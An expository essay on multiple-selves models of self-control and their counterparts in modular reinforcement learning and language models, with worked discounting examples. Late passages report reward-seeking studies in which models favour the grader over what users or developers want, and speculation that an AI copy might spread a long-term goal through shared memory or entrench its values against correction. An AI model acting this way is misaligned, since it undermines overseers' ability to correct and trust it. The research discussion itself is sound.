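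The psychiatrist George Ainslie developed the best-known account of self-control as bargaining. It starts from hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward loses value quickly over short delays and slowly over long ones. The usual formula is

V = A / (1 + kD),

where *A* is the size of the reward, *D* is the delay and *k* measures impatience.

Suppose *k* is 1 per day. A drink is worth 10 at the moment of drinking, and refusing it leads to a good day's work worth 15 one day later. Two days before the drink, it is worth about 3.3 and the work about 3.8, so the person plans to stay sober. When the drink is at hand, it is worth 10 and the work only 7.5, so the preference reverses although the person has learned nothing new. This can't happen with a constant discount factor, because moving both rewards closer by the same amount raises their values in the same proportion.

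A review of Ainslie's *Breakdown of Will* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes a drinker like the writer John Cheever, who makes plans in the morning and frustrates them in the afternoon. He has to get through the hours in which he prefers the drink. He could make alcohol unavailable in advance, but Ainslie also wants to explain willpower, which has to work while the drinker can still drink.

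In Ainslie's *"Eyes open" self-control*, a person's successive motivational states are in a "limited warfare" relationship, which the person can partly resolve by treating it as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In a single round of that game, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect. Suppose the drinker faces the same choice on eight days in a row. Judged on the first day, with the drink at hand, the eight outcomes have these total values:

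| | Sober on the seven later days | Drinks on the seven later days |
|---|---|---|
| Sober today | 27.4 | 24.7 |
| Drinks today | 29.9 | 27.2 |

Drinking today adds 2.5 regardless of what happens later. Yet staying sober on all eight days is worth slightly more than drinking on all eight, because hyperbolic discounting leaves distant rewards with a fair amount of value, and at a distance the work is worth more than the drink. With a constant discount factor, adding more days would never change which series the drinker prefers.

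The drinker can escape the dilemma by treating today's choice as a precedent. People predict their later choices from the present one, which gives them a reason to choose well now. Ainslie calls this recursive self-prediction. A personal rule, such as never drinking on a weekday, makes clear which choices count as precedents. In the eight-day example, staying sober today is better only if a drink would lower the chance of later sobriety by at least 91 percentage points. Over 30 days, a drop of 31 points is enough because the precedent affects more days.

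This differs from Rubinstein's alternating-offers model, in which neither party gets anything until both agree, so each can make the other wait. The drinker's short-run motive can act alone. It is strongest just when the drink is within reach, and once he drinks, there is nothing left to negotiate that day. The long-run motive can't hold out for better terms. Its only leverage is what the drinker expects to follow from a lapse.

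In Rubinstein's model, the long-run value gains from the other side's impatience, whereas in Ainslie's account impatience at the moment of choice makes an agreement harder to keep. If *k* were 2 instead of 1, eight sober days would be worth about 16 to the drinker at that moment and eight days of drinking about 20, so the rule would fail even if every drink set a perfect precedent. The successive states all discount along the same curve and differ only in their distance from the drink, so none is more patient than another.

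Resolutions, lapses and excuses fit this account well. But a preference reversal shows only that a person doesn't discount at a constant rate, not that the person predicts later choices from present ones, let alone that any negotiation takes place.

### Planners, doers and the cost of control

Economists have also modelled self-control without recursive self-prediction. In *An Economic Theory of Self-Control* (1981), Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin divide a person into a planner, who cares about the person's whole life, and a series of doers. Each doer exists for one period and cares only about consumption in that period. The current doer controls spending and would spend everything available if left alone.

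The planner can restrain the doer by changing its incentives, for instance by making extravagance feel bad, or by limiting its options, as a pension plan does by taking money out of each pay cheque. Thaler and Shefrin compare this relationship to the one between a firm's owners and its managers.

A doer has a discount factor of zero. Against a doer, Rubinstein's formula would give a long-run value with a discount factor of 0.99 all the control if it proposed first and 99% if it proposed second. Thaler and Shefrin's planner lacks this advantage because the doer can act without an agreement. Any influence the planner has over the doer causes discomfort or reduces flexibility.

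Drew Fudenberg and David Levine's *A Dual-Self Model of Impulse Control* (2006) puts this cost at the centre. A patient long-run self faces a series of short-run selves that enjoy the same things but ignore the future. In each period, the long-run self can make an effort to change what the short-run self wants before the short-run self acts. Together they behave the same way as a single person who subtracts a cost of self-control from the benefits of each plan. The cost depends on how much immediate pleasure the person gives up.

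Suppose a temptation offers 10 units of pleasure now, while resisting it brings later benefits worth 12 units to the long-run self today. If the effort of self-control subtracts a tenth of the pleasure given up, or 1 unit, resisting is worth 11 and the long-run self resists. If it subtracts three tenths, resisting is worth only 9 and the long-run self gives in. Greater patience could raise the value of the later benefits, but it would not reduce the effort of self-control.

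The form of the cost also matters, according to Liu, Friedman and Weidenholzer (2025) in *Allocation among multiple selves*. Suppose the long-run self faces three such temptations at once. If control still costs a tenth of the total pleasure given up, the self resists all three. If the cost instead grows with the square of that total, so that resisting one temptation costs 1 and resisting three costs 9, the self resists only one. Two equally patient people could therefore behave very differently.

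### An allocator above two sub-selves

In Liu and colleagues' model, a central executive called Ego divides a budget, which could also stand for time or attention, between two sub-selves, Cold and Hot. Ego has no tastes of its own and wants both sub-selves to be satisfied. Both like ordinary goods and a temptation good such as chocolate, but Hot cares relatively more about the temptation good. Because they share a body, each benefits from whatever the other buys.

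In a worked example, Cold would spend 40% of the whole budget on chocolate if it controlled everything, and Hot would spend 70%. What happens when they share the budget depends on how much of it Cold receives:

- If Cold receives less than 30%, Hot gets the combination it likes best. Cold spends its money on ordinary goods, and Hot buys correspondingly fewer of them.
- If Cold receives more than 60%, it can offset Hot's purchases in the same way and gets its own ideal.
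- Between these limits, Hot buys only chocolate and Cold buys only ordinary goods. Each would have bought some of both if it had controlled the whole budget.

Ego always chooses a division between the two sub-selves' ideals. Starting from one sub-self's ideal, a small shift toward the other's barely hurts the first and clearly helps the second, so Ego gains by making it. If Ego cares equally about both in this example, Cold receives about 46% of the budget and the person spends the remaining 54% on chocolate.

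A motive that pushes hard in one direction may therefore be less extreme than it looks. The orchard agent's fruit value might favor only picking because the tree value already leads the agent to prune. If the fruit value alone guided the agent, it might still prune a little.

This model requires less of its parties than Rubinstein's does. Liu and colleagues point out that simple agents that only adapt to each other typically reach the same kind of equilibrium, so the model might apply to shards that can't look ahead. It can also produce the payoffs of the Nash bargaining solution if Ego gives equal weight to the logarithms of the two sub-selves' gains over some baseline. Ego divides the budget once, without any offers or waiting, so an outcome that looks like a bargain need not come from bargaining.

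### Two selves in the shopping basket

The most detailed behavioural data come from food shopping. *A new year, a new you* (Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues, 2019) studied 3,645 people in Britain who lived alone and scanned all their groceries at home. The records run from 2005 to 2011, and the main analysis follows each person for at least 24 months. The study grouped the food and soft drinks into 85 goods.

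In their model, a healthy self enjoys only healthy foods and an unhealthy self only unhealthy ones. Each has stable tastes, but their relative bargaining weight can change from month to month. The share of spending on healthy food then indicates the healthy self's weight.

The model fits the purchases of almost 20% of the shoppers exactly. For the others, reducing the budgets by about 1% on average would remove the contradictions. About twice as many people pass this test as pass a test for a single self with stable tastes, and the two-selves model fits better for around two thirds of the sample. Part of this success comes from the extra freedom in the model. Cherchye and colleagues let the boundary between healthy and unhealthy food differ from person to person and chose the boundary that made the two-selves model fit best.

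Neither self fully controls what a person buys. The typical shopper spent 52% of the food budget on healthy food, but each person's share varied considerably from month to month. On average, the proportion of calories from healthy food was highest in January and lowest in December. The median fall between the first and last quarters of the year was about five percentage points, as large as the gap between normal-weight and obese shoppers. A separate survey of 42,062 households, which included food eaten away from home, also found a decline over the year.

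Prices, food budgets, advertising and weather explained about 23% of the monthly variation within each person in the 2019 draft, and about a fifth in the published version (Cherchye 2020). The remaining swings were larger among poorer and younger people. Their standard deviation was 9.1 percentage points in the lowest income group and 6.5 in the highest. People who described themselves as impulsive had only slightly larger swings than others (7.7 points compared with 7.4).

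If patience determined the two selves' weights, the weights should be fairly stable, since people have no obvious reason to become more patient every January and less patient by December. The patient self's weight also declines over the year, whereas it would grow if the selves were trading early control for late control. A New Year's resolution that loses its force after a few lapses seems a better explanation, and it is closer to Ainslie's account.

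These purchases can't show whether the selves bargain. Cherchye and colleagues acknowledge that their data would look the same if the selves didn't cooperate, because in the model neither self benefits from the other's food. The model also contains no discount factors, so it doesn't distinguish buying vegetables out of concern for one's health in thirty years from buying them because one likes them.

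### Value signals in the brain

Brain imaging once seemed to show an impatient system competing with a patient one. In *Separate Neural Systems Value Immediate and Delayed Monetary Rewards* (2004), Samuel McClure and colleagues scanned 14 people as they chose between smaller, earlier payments and larger, later ones. Some regions closely connected with the dopamine system, including the ventral striatum, were more active when one of the payments was available immediately. Parts of the prefrontal and parietal cortex were active whatever the delay, and people tended to choose the later payment when activity there was relatively high.

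Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher challenged this interpretation in *The Neural Correlates of Subjective Value During Intertemporal Choice* (2007). They scanned ten people and compared brain activity with how steeply each person's choices discounted delayed money. In the ventral striatum and two other regions, activity followed the value that the person placed on the delayed payment. If these regions served only an impatient party, their activity should have fallen more steeply with delay than that value did. Tracking overall value would also explain McClure and colleagues' result more simply, since people value immediate money more and the regions would therefore respond to it more strongly.

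Later findings mostly favour a common value signal. In *Pubertal testosterone correlates with adolescent impatience and dorsal striatal activity*, part of the ventral striatum was more active when adolescents chose the larger, later reward, which would be odd if that region belonged to an impatient self. *The date/delay effect in intertemporal choice* describes a model in which one system computes how much each option is worth and another compares the options, with no rival selves. But the review *How Costs Influence Decision Values for Mixed Outcomes* finds no agreement on what each brain region contributes to choices over time.

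Brain stimulation can test whether a region influences patience, which a scan alone can't do. *The right temporoparietal junction enables delay of gratification* used magnetic stimulation to disrupt this junction, a region towards the back of the brain. The results suggest that the region helps people wait by strengthening their focus on their own future. A person could therefore become more patient by picturing the future more vividly, without any change in the balance of power between two parties inside the person.

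Neither method alone could identify a bargain. Even if two systems valued the future differently, researchers would still have to show that one could reject the other's proposal and that losses from delay affected the result.

There is better evidence that single brain cells have different time horizons. In *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025) recorded 50 dopamine neurons in eight mice. Each of four odours predicted water after a different delay (0.6, 1.5, 3.75 or about 9.4 seconds). The neurons generally responded less to odours that predicted a longer wait, but the decline was much steeper in some than in others. Two example neurons had discount factors of 0.72 and 0.34 per second. A reward delayed by 3.75 seconds would keep about 29% of its value at the first rate and less than 2% at the second.

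Masset and colleagues report that neurons' discount factors in this task correlated with their discount factors in another. The discount factor therefore seems to be a property of the cell. Masset told Harvard's Department of Molecular and Cellular Biology that researchers had previously taken this variation among neurons for noise. *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* found that the time horizons of dopamine signals in rats also differ across the striatum.

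Unlike the orchard agent's two values, these neurons all responded to the prospect of the same water. In Masset and colleagues' model, a decoder compares their signals to work out when a reward will come and how large it will be. With only one discount factor, a small reward soon can look the same as a large reward later. A short-horizon neuron in this model supplies information and doesn't compete with the others to bring about a different outcome.

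An agent with several discount factors can reverse its preferences even without any bargaining. In *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations*, Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2009) modelled an agent made up of many "micro-agents", each with its own constant discount factor. The agent as a whole discounted hyperbolically, which allows such reversals.

The orchard agent's two values can produce such a reversal. Suppose the planner averages their valuations and must choose between 100 kilos of fruit and 103 kilos one month later. If the first crop is available now, the later one is worth the equivalent of only 97 kilos now, so the planner takes the 100. If both dates are 50 months further away, the two crops are worth the equivalent of 30.5 and 31.1 kilos now, so the planner prefers to wait for the larger one. The agent would change its mind as the harvest approached,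 much as Ainslie's drinker does, even though its values had never negotiated.

### One planner, one goal at a time

Another objection is that motives in a human brain can't plan against one another. Complex planning seems to need the global workspace, a set of closely connected higher brain regions that can follow only one line of strategic thought at a time. Many goals may compete for this workspace at once, but only through learned associations. Someone who closes a web page to avoid an angry reply may simply have learned that closing it brings relief, which requires no strategy.

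If the brain has one planner that serves different goals in turn, those goals cannot bargain through alternating offers, which require two parties who are present at the same time and can both look ahead. A person can still plan for whichever goal they are currently serving, for instance by hiding the biscuits from their later self. Ainslie's account largely survives this objection because it needs only successive states of one person.

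Defenders of subagents reply that much purposeful processing happens in parallel and outside awareness, and they point to self-deception. A person who is trying to save money may feel an urge to order a pizza quickly, before the price comes to mind. This looks like one motive outwitting another, but it could also be a habit, if hurried orders have led to pizza before. The two are hard to tell apart by introspection, since both would feel like the same urge.

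Motives that can't negotiate can still block change. Kaj Sotala, who has written a series of essays on subagents in the human mind, suggests that people often fail to adopt a good habit because some of their subsystems favour it while others remain unconvinced. The old behaviour continues while they disagree, which in bargaining terms makes it an inside option. If the old habit is drinking, this option favours the short-run motive.

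## Learning systems with several time horizons

It is hard to tell whether a person's urge comes from a separate part with its own goal. Some artificial agents clearly have such parts, because engineers built the parts and can read the numbers inside them. In modular reinforcement learning, an agent consists of several modules, each learning from its own reward. The orchard agent could have a tree module, rewarded for healthy trees, and a fruit module, rewarded for fruit in the basket. The agent can do only one thing at a time, so another component, the arbiter, turns the modules' numbers into a single action.

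Those numbers are usually Q-values. A module's Q-value for an action estimates the total discounted reward the module will collect if the agent takes that action now. Suppose the two modules have these Q-values:

| | Prune | Water | Pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree module | 10 | 9 | 4 |
| Fruit module | 3 | 5 | 6 |

If each module could only recommend its highest-scoring action, the arbiter would have to choose between pruning and picking. The full table also shows that watering scores nearly as high for both modules.

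### Adding up the modules' values

*Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003) proposed an arbiter that adds up the modules' Q-values for each action and takes the action with the highest total. In this example, that action is watering, with a total of 14.

The quality of the agent's policy depends on how its modules learn. Under an algorithm called Sarsa, a module learns what an action is worth given what the agent actually does afterwards, including when the arbiter overrules the module. Under ordinary Q-learning, it learns what the action would be worth if the agent followed that module alone from the next step on. Russell and Zimdars showed that the modules lead to the best policy for the agent as a whole if they use Sarsa, but not if they use Q-learning.

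A small example shows how Q-learning can go wrong. The agent can walk to the trees, which gives the tree module a reward of 1, or to the fruit, which gives the fruit module a reward of 1. Either walk ends the day. The agent can also stand still for a step. Each Q-learning module values standing still as if the agent would next walk to that module's goal, so the two estimates are 0.99 and 0.90. They add up to 1.89, while either walk scores 1, so the agent stands still. The totals are the same at the next step, so it stands still again. This standstill comes from a mistake in the estimates and benefits neither module, though from outside it looks like two parties holding out against each other. Under Sarsa, the estimated value of standing still falls as the agent finds that no reward follows, and it starts to walk.

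The guarantee for Sarsa holds only if the modules share a discount factor, because otherwise the sum of their values does not equal the value of their summed rewards. With different factors, an arbiter that keeps adding the values with fixed weights can reverse its own plans, as Pitis's agent did by always planning to work tomorrow.

Different discount factors also give the modules different weights in the sum. A reward of 1 per step for ever is worth 1/(1 − d) to a module with discount factor *d*. That is 100 for the tree module and 10 for the fruit module, although both receive the same rewards. An action that raises the tree module's reward by 0.1 per step for ever adds 10 to the total, the same as an action that raises the fruit module's reward by 1 per step for ever. The arbiter favours the patient module tenfold here because of this difference in scale, without any bargaining between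 the modules.

How large the difference is depends on how long an action's effects last:

| How long a reward of 1 per step lasts | Value to the tree module | Value to the fruit module |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 1 | 1 |
| 10 steps | 9.6 | 6.5 |
| 50 steps | 39.5 | 9.9 |
| For ever | 100 | 10 |

The result can look like a bargain. Suppose each module's reward per step is the logarithm of its share of control, and the arbiter must choose one permanent split. It then maximises 100·ln x + 10·ln(1 − x), where *x* is the tree module's share, and chooses x = 100/110, or about 91%. Rubinstein's model gives the patient tree module the same share when rounds are very short. An observer who saw only the split couldn't tell whether it came from bargaining or from an arbiter maximising a sum. If the arbiter instead chooses a new split at every step, and each split affects only that step's rewards, the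 discount factors don't affect the choice and each module gets half.

The arbiter can correct for the difference in scale by multiplying each module's values by 1 − d, which makes a permanent reward worth 1 to both. But a single immediate reward of 1 then counts as 0.01 for the tree module and 0.10 for the fruit module, so the correction replaces a bias toward the tree module with a bias toward the fruit module.

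Reward units, like patience, can give one module more influence than another. If one programmer measures fruit in kilos and another scores trees from 0 to 1, the fruit module will dominate any sum, and measuring fruit in tonnes would reverse this without changing what either module prefers. When several modules serve one overall goal, that goal determines how to weigh their rewards against each other, but there is no such standard when their goals really conflict. The arbiter could ignore the sizes and use only each module's ranking of the actions, but Arrow's theorem, a classic result about voting, shows that no such rule can satisfy all of a few modest requirements when there are three or more actions. Or the designer could give the arbiter its own reward for judging between modules, in which case it would choose according to its own goal and treat the modules' preferences as advice.

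Alternating offers avoid this problem. A party compares accepting now with refusing and getting something later, and multiplying all its payoffs by ten scales both options equally. The formula for the shares therefore includes discount factors but not the units in which payoffs are measured.

### Giving the step to the module with most to lose

Another way to arbitrate is to consider what each module would lose if overruled. The computer scientist Mark Humphrys introduced this approach in *W-learning* (1995) as a way for modules inside one robot to compete directly for control. Q-values are usually used only to find a module's best action, but Humphrys points out in *Action selection in a hypothetical house robot* that they also show how much worse off the module is if the robot does something else, and so where it can compromise with little loss.

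Each module has a number called W for each situation. When another module wins control, the losing module adds the reward it received to the discounted value of the situation that followed, and subtracts the total from the value it had predicted for its own highest-valued action. Its W gradually moves toward this shortfall, and the module with the highest W takes control the next time that situation occurs. A module can update its W without information about which other modules it is competing with.

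In the first table, the tree module loses 6 if the agent picks, and the fruit module loses 3 if the agent prunes, so W-learning settles on pruning. It misses watering, where each module would lose only 1, because it always selects the winning module's highest-valued action. Humphrys (1997), in *Action selection methods using reinforcement learning*, calls the aim "Minimize the Worst Unhappiness". He expects it to work better than adding up values, but concedes in *Minimize the Worst Unhappiness (revisited)* that W-learning may not be the ideal way to achieve it. When modules don't share the same actions, the agent can learn how bad an outcome is for each module only by trying it, and it can't try every combination.

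Suppose each module has one job with a reward of 1, the agent can do only one job at this step, and the other can wait. Waiting one step reduces the tree module's discounted reward by 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 and the fruit module's by 1 − 0.90 = 0.10. W-learning therefore gives the step to the fruit module. A summing arbiter would also put fruit first, since that order gives a total of 1 + 0.99 = 1.99, while trees first gives only 1 + 0.90 = 1.90.

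W-learning lets the party that loses more by waiting go first, which is the reverse of Rubinstein's bargaining result, where that party has to accept a smaller share.

Doing the urgent job first does little harm if it happens once. But if another crate of fruit ripens at every step, the agent may never prune, because the tree module always loses 0.01 from one more delay and the fruit module always loses 0.10. W-learning leaves out the accumulating loss because it values the next situation as if the tree module's action would be chosen there. If the tree module's estimate included eleven delays in a row, its loss would be 0.105, slightly more than the fruit module loses by waiting once.

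The tree module wins when a decision has lasting consequences. If picking now would damage branches and lower its reward by 0.002 per step forever, it would lose about 0.2, twice what the fruit module loses from a short delay. W-learning thus lets the short-run module decide matters that can wait and the long-run module decide those that can't be undone. This is a fairly sensible way to run an orchard, except that work never gets done if it can always wait another day.

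### What researchers have measured in trained networks

Engineers gave these modules separate rewards and discount factors. In a network that learns from a single reward, any such parts are unlabelled, so researchers have to look for them.

In an early study from 2023, Ulisse Mini, Alex Turner and colleagues examined a network that had learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner. In other mazes, it sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. The researchers found eleven channels inside the network that tracked the cheese's position, and they could partly redirect the agent by changing the activity in those channels. This is good evidence for an internal component that represents one goal, but it doesn't show how that component weighs the future.

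The doughnut-and-mirror proposal, *A framework and open questions for game theoretic shard modeling*, would test shards more directly. An agent would step in four directions or eat on a grid where each square holds a doughnut, a mirror or nothing. Besides the reward and delayed penalty for eating, it would get +0.5 for passing up a square with a doughnut, to encourage a shard that avoids doughnuts. The experimenter would then fit a table of each shard's bid in each context and use it to predict the agent's moves. In a discussion of the idea, the proposal's author says it would count against a particular set of shards if no consistent function from contexts to bids predicted the agent's behaviour, or if the function were no shorter than a list of the agent's move in every situation.

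That experiment varies what the agent sees but not how long it has to wait. To study patience, an experimenter would also have to vary how long the agent waits for the doughnut and for the mirror's benefits, and check whether each shard's bid falls at its own rate.

There is more evidence about the patience of whole language models. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked models to choose between $1,000 now and amounts from half to thirty times as much after one to sixty months. For each delay, they estimated the future sum that a model valued the same as $1,000 now, which gave them a discount curve. GPT-4o's choices fitted a hyperbolic curve closely and a constant discount rate poorly. The hyperbolic curve generally fitted better in larger models. The main analysis excludes models whose answers formed no consistent curve.

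Mazeika and colleagues take this to mean that larger models give considerable weight to the distant future. A hyperbolic curve does keep more value at long delays than a curve with a constant discount rate that starts equally steep, but we can't tell from its shape alone how steep it is overall or what produces it. Averaging the orchard agent's two values gives the same kind of declining impatience, and a model with a single valuation copied from human writing could show it too.

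*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) examines the internals of a small model, Qwen3-4B, and also compares language models with people. The hyperbolic discount rate, *k*, was about 0.013 for people and below 0.005 for the models, three to eight times lower. If *k* is per day, as is usual for the questionnaire used, a payment 30 days away keeps about 72% of its value for the people and at least 87% for the models.

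These figures are fragile, since letting the models reason step by step increased present bias in the 4-billion-parameter model and produced a paradoxical patience in an 8-billion-parameter one. In another test, Qwen3-4B was given a deadline and chose between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years. When the deadline was one to five years away, only the $20,000 could arrive in time, but the model chose the larger sum in 47 to 53% of cases, and its choice depended mostly on the order of the options. Among 29 other models, only frontier ones such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose coherently at least 95% of the time. A model can therefore appear patient without taking timing into account.

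Rios-Sialer and colleagues used four methods to trace Qwen3-4B's preference between sooner and later outcomes to layers 17 to 35, and attention at layer 24 was prominent in most of the results. They could also shift the preference by adding a vector to the model's activations at layer 22. This raised the relative odds of a long-term answer by a factor of about 3.4 and moved open-ended answers from dealing with emergencies towards strategy. Steering only a fifth stronger degraded the output.

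The evidence doesn't support locating a patient value in those layers, which also carry unrelated information, including how reliable a chain of reasoning has been so far. The vector moves the whole model's preference in either direction. It might do this by adjusting a single setting or by strengthening one of several components with fixed horizons, and the experiment can't distinguish the two.

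Measured patience also shifts with the wording of a prompt. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's "manipulability" as how much its choices change between prompts that stress the future and prompts that stress the present. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini, chose later payments when the prompt stressed the future. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), researchers steered models towards emotions and had them choose between a payment today and a larger one later. When steered towards sadness, several models didn't consistently choose to wait more often as the reward for waiting grew. Shard theorists would expect context to activate different values, but a model that merely follows the tone of its instructions would change its answers in the same way.

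None of these studies measures a separate discount rate for each component. Masset and colleagues measured separate rates for single dopamine neurons in mice, but those neurons all signalled the same reward. For language models, there is only one discount curve per model or per prompt, which can't show whether a patient component is outweighing an impatient one.

### Selection as a rival explanation

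Even if long-run values turned out to control most of what a trained agent does, that could be because training strengthened them rather than because they bargained for control.

*Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) quotes a definition of a cognitive pattern as a computation inside an AI that affects its actions, often only in certain contexts. The pattern's influence is the degree to which the actions would have been different without it. Cognitive patterns are similar to shards, but they gain or lose influence through selection and don't need to foresee anything.

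Selection can favour broad patterns because they succeed, and are reinforced, on more kinds of task. Suppose every success multiplies the weight of the pattern behind it by 1.1. With one kind of task, a narrow habit and a broad strategy that both solve it grow at the same rate, so whichever was more common at the start stays ahead. With ten kinds of task and ten rounds of training on each, each narrow habit succeeds in only ten rounds, and its weight grows by a factor of about 2.6. The broad strategy succeeds in all 100 rounds, and its weight grows by a factor of almost 14,000, so it would overtake the habits even if it had started a thousand times rarer.

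Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and co-authors, aims to make such reasoning quantitative. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that describes the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward for its own sake. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis with a toy model, in which enough variety in the tasks lets reward-seeking dominate after training, however improbable it was before.

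The experimental evidence on reward-seeking is mixed. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run and taught each that its grader would reward one thing while its users or developers wanted another. Later versions were more likely to do what the grader would reward. In December 2026, a pseudonymous researcher, vigji, tried to reproduce this in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* and did not find the effect. That study used Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). So a broad strategy like reward-seeking doesn't take over in every training run.

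Long-run values could benefit from the same process. Taking care of what one depends on helps in nearly every task with delayed consequences, whereas a habit of grabbing ripe fruit helps only at harvest. Varied training might then make the long-run value dominant, as the patience thesis predicts. But training could instead favor short-run values if episodes end after a few steps or the algorithm discounts steeply, because actions whose benefits come years later would then earn little or no reward.

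### Telling selection from bargaining

The growth of a trait under selection can be measured. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that it follows the Price equation, which biologists use to track traits from one generation to the next. Give each response *a* to a prompt *x* a score *s* for how strongly it shows the trait. Let ω be the response's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. The change in the average score is then

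ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω·Δs].

The first term, selection, is positive when training makes responses with the trait more likely. The second term covers changes in the score of an unchanged response. It is zero if the score depends only on the prompt and the response, but can matter if the score measures something inside the model. Suppose 30% of the orchard agent's decisions favour the trees, and one training step multiplies the probability of those decisions by 1.1. The tree-favouring share rises to 33%, so the covariance is 0.33 − 0.30 = 0.03.

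A trait can spread this way without being rewarded. Soubki and colleagues first trained a table of 512 prompts with 16 possible actions each. They rewarded only the quality of an action, and a second trait rose or fell depending on whether it tended to occur in good actions. They then trained a small language model on arithmetic questions that came with a suggested answer, which was right between 10 and 90% of the time depending on the run. They rewarded only correct answers. They measured how far wrong suggestions pulled the model's answers, and the Price equation closely accounted for the changes in that pull. Patience might likewise spread in an agent because patient plans happen to be the ones that succeed.

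A good fit to the equation is still compatible with bargaining, because for a score that depends only on prompts and responses, the equation is true by definition, whatever changed the probabilities. To support selection, an experimenter has to connect those changes to reward. One way is to train orchard agents on tasks where tree-favouring and fruit-favouring decisions earn the same reward on average. If the long-run value still gained control in run after run, selection by reward would be a poor explanation. The experimenter could also vary the number of different tasks while keeping each value's discount rate fixed. Selection predicts that this variety will matter, but the bargaining formula doesn't include it.

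A sharper test would freeze the network's weights and change how much one of the values loses by waiting. Selection works only while the weights change, whereas a bargain takes place each time the agent decides. Suppose the agent has never seen a cold store and now learns that the orchard has one. The fruit value's effective discount factor rises from 0.90 to 0.995, while the tree value's stays at 0.99.

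| How the agent settles the conflict | Effect of the cold store on the fruit value |
|---|---|
| Alternating offers, with the tree value proposing first | Its share of control rises from about 8% to about 67% |
| W-learning | It loses the present step, since waiting costs it 0.005 and the tree value 0.01 |
| Summed values | It also loses the present step: trees first scores 1.995 and fruit first 1.99 |
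| A fixed habit left by training | No change |

Only bargaining gives the fruit value more control because that value can now tolerate a delay. The cold store has to be new to the agent, because otherwise training could have produced a habit for that situation too.

The test also requires measuring each value's influence and discount rate inside the agent. The experimenter could estimate a value's influence by suppressing its component and measuring how far the action probabilities move. To estimate its discount rate, the experimenter could suppress the other component, offer the agent a choice involving what the remaining one values, such as 100 kilos of fruit now or more fruit later, and find the point of indifference, as Mazeika and colleagues did with money. Both steps assume that the components can be separated cleanly. The cheese channels in the maze network were separable enough to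 allow partial control, but the layers that carry time preference in Qwen3-4B also carry so much else that removing them would not isolate a single value.

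## The argument that short-run values will not defend themselves

A long-run value might also gain control without bargaining, by doing something now that will weaken a rival later. Suppose the orchard agent has booked pickers for the season after next, and the tree value gets the planner to cancel the booking. The fruit value will lose by this, but not for almost two years, and it gives little weight to anything so far away, so it might let the cancellation go through.

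This route to control requires one value that can plan ahead and another that cares too little about the future to resist. It doesn't require agreement, so it doesn't matter whether shards can make and refuse offers.

### The morning after a party

A reader's comment on *Towards sub-agent dynamics and conflict* illustrates the argument with an example credited to Jake Mendel. Someone who gets drunk at a party and feels terrible the next morning has a short-run motive to drink and have fun, and a long-run motive to be productive. In the morning, the long-run motive has a reason to weaken the short-run one, perhaps by getting the person to commit to not drinking again. The short-run motive would lose many future parties, but it doesn't care enough about them to fight back. The commenter concludes that the long-run motive should, in theory, eventually win.

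Strotz's *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955), an early formal treatment of people who restrict their own later behaviour, opens with Odysseus asking his sailors to tie him up and to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. He gives this order before he hears the Sirens. The party example has similar timing, which makes it weaker evidence about patience. On a morning with a hangover and no drink in sight, the motive to drink may fail to resist a restriction only because it is inactive. An inactive long-run motive would not resist either. A better example would have a short-run motive that is fully active and still does not resist.

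Some writers on AI make the same argument. According to *Myopia Mythology*, an extremely short-sighted system would not resist any modification, because it doesn't care about the future. This is an advantage for an engineer who wants to correct the system. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* considers AIs that mainly want to score well in training and tests. If one running copy picked up an ambitious long-term goal, it might spread the goal to other copies through shared memory files or code. According to the essay, long-term goals are somewhat likely to win such a conflict, because a goal like maximising the current reward gives a copy less reason to protect its influence. The essay describes this analysis as speculative. No published experiment appears to have shown one learned value deliberately weakening another in advance.

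### What each value has at stake

Suppose the long-run value can take a step now that will transfer 0.1 of control per step from the short-run value to itself, starting at step 20 and continuing forever. To a value with discount factor *d*, that stream is worth 0.1·d^20/(1 − d) now:

Long-run value: 0.1 · 0.99^20 / 0.01 ≈ 8.2

Short-run value: 0.1 · 0.90^20 / 0.10 ≈ 0.12

The long-run value would give up about 67 times as much present control to win the stream as the short-run value would to keep it. Even if the long-run value started with sole control, it could give up all of it for eight steps and still gain overall. The short-run value would give up at most about an eighth of the control for a single step. Each value compares its own present control with its own future control, so the result doesn't depend on the units used to measure payoffs.

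The difference grows quickly if the transfer starts later:

| Transfer starts at step | Worth to the long-run value now | Worth to the short-run value now | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 20 | 8.2 | 0.12 | 67 |
| 50 | 6.1 | 0.005 | about 1,170 |

The long-run value can therefore reduce resistance, with little loss to itself, by choosing measures that take effect later. Postponing the transfer from now to step 20 reduces the long-run value's gain by 18% and the short-run value's reason to resist by 88%.

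Present bias also matters less here than in bargaining. A β of 0.7 cut the long-run value's bargained share to 27%, but here it only reduces what the stream is worth to the long-run value from 8.2 to 5.7, which is still 47 times what the stream is worth to the short-run value.

But even a small stake can motivate a defence. If the short-run value can block the measure without giving anything up, it will do so for 0.12 as readily as for 8.2. The 67-fold difference matters only if resisting means giving something up, such as some of today's fruit.

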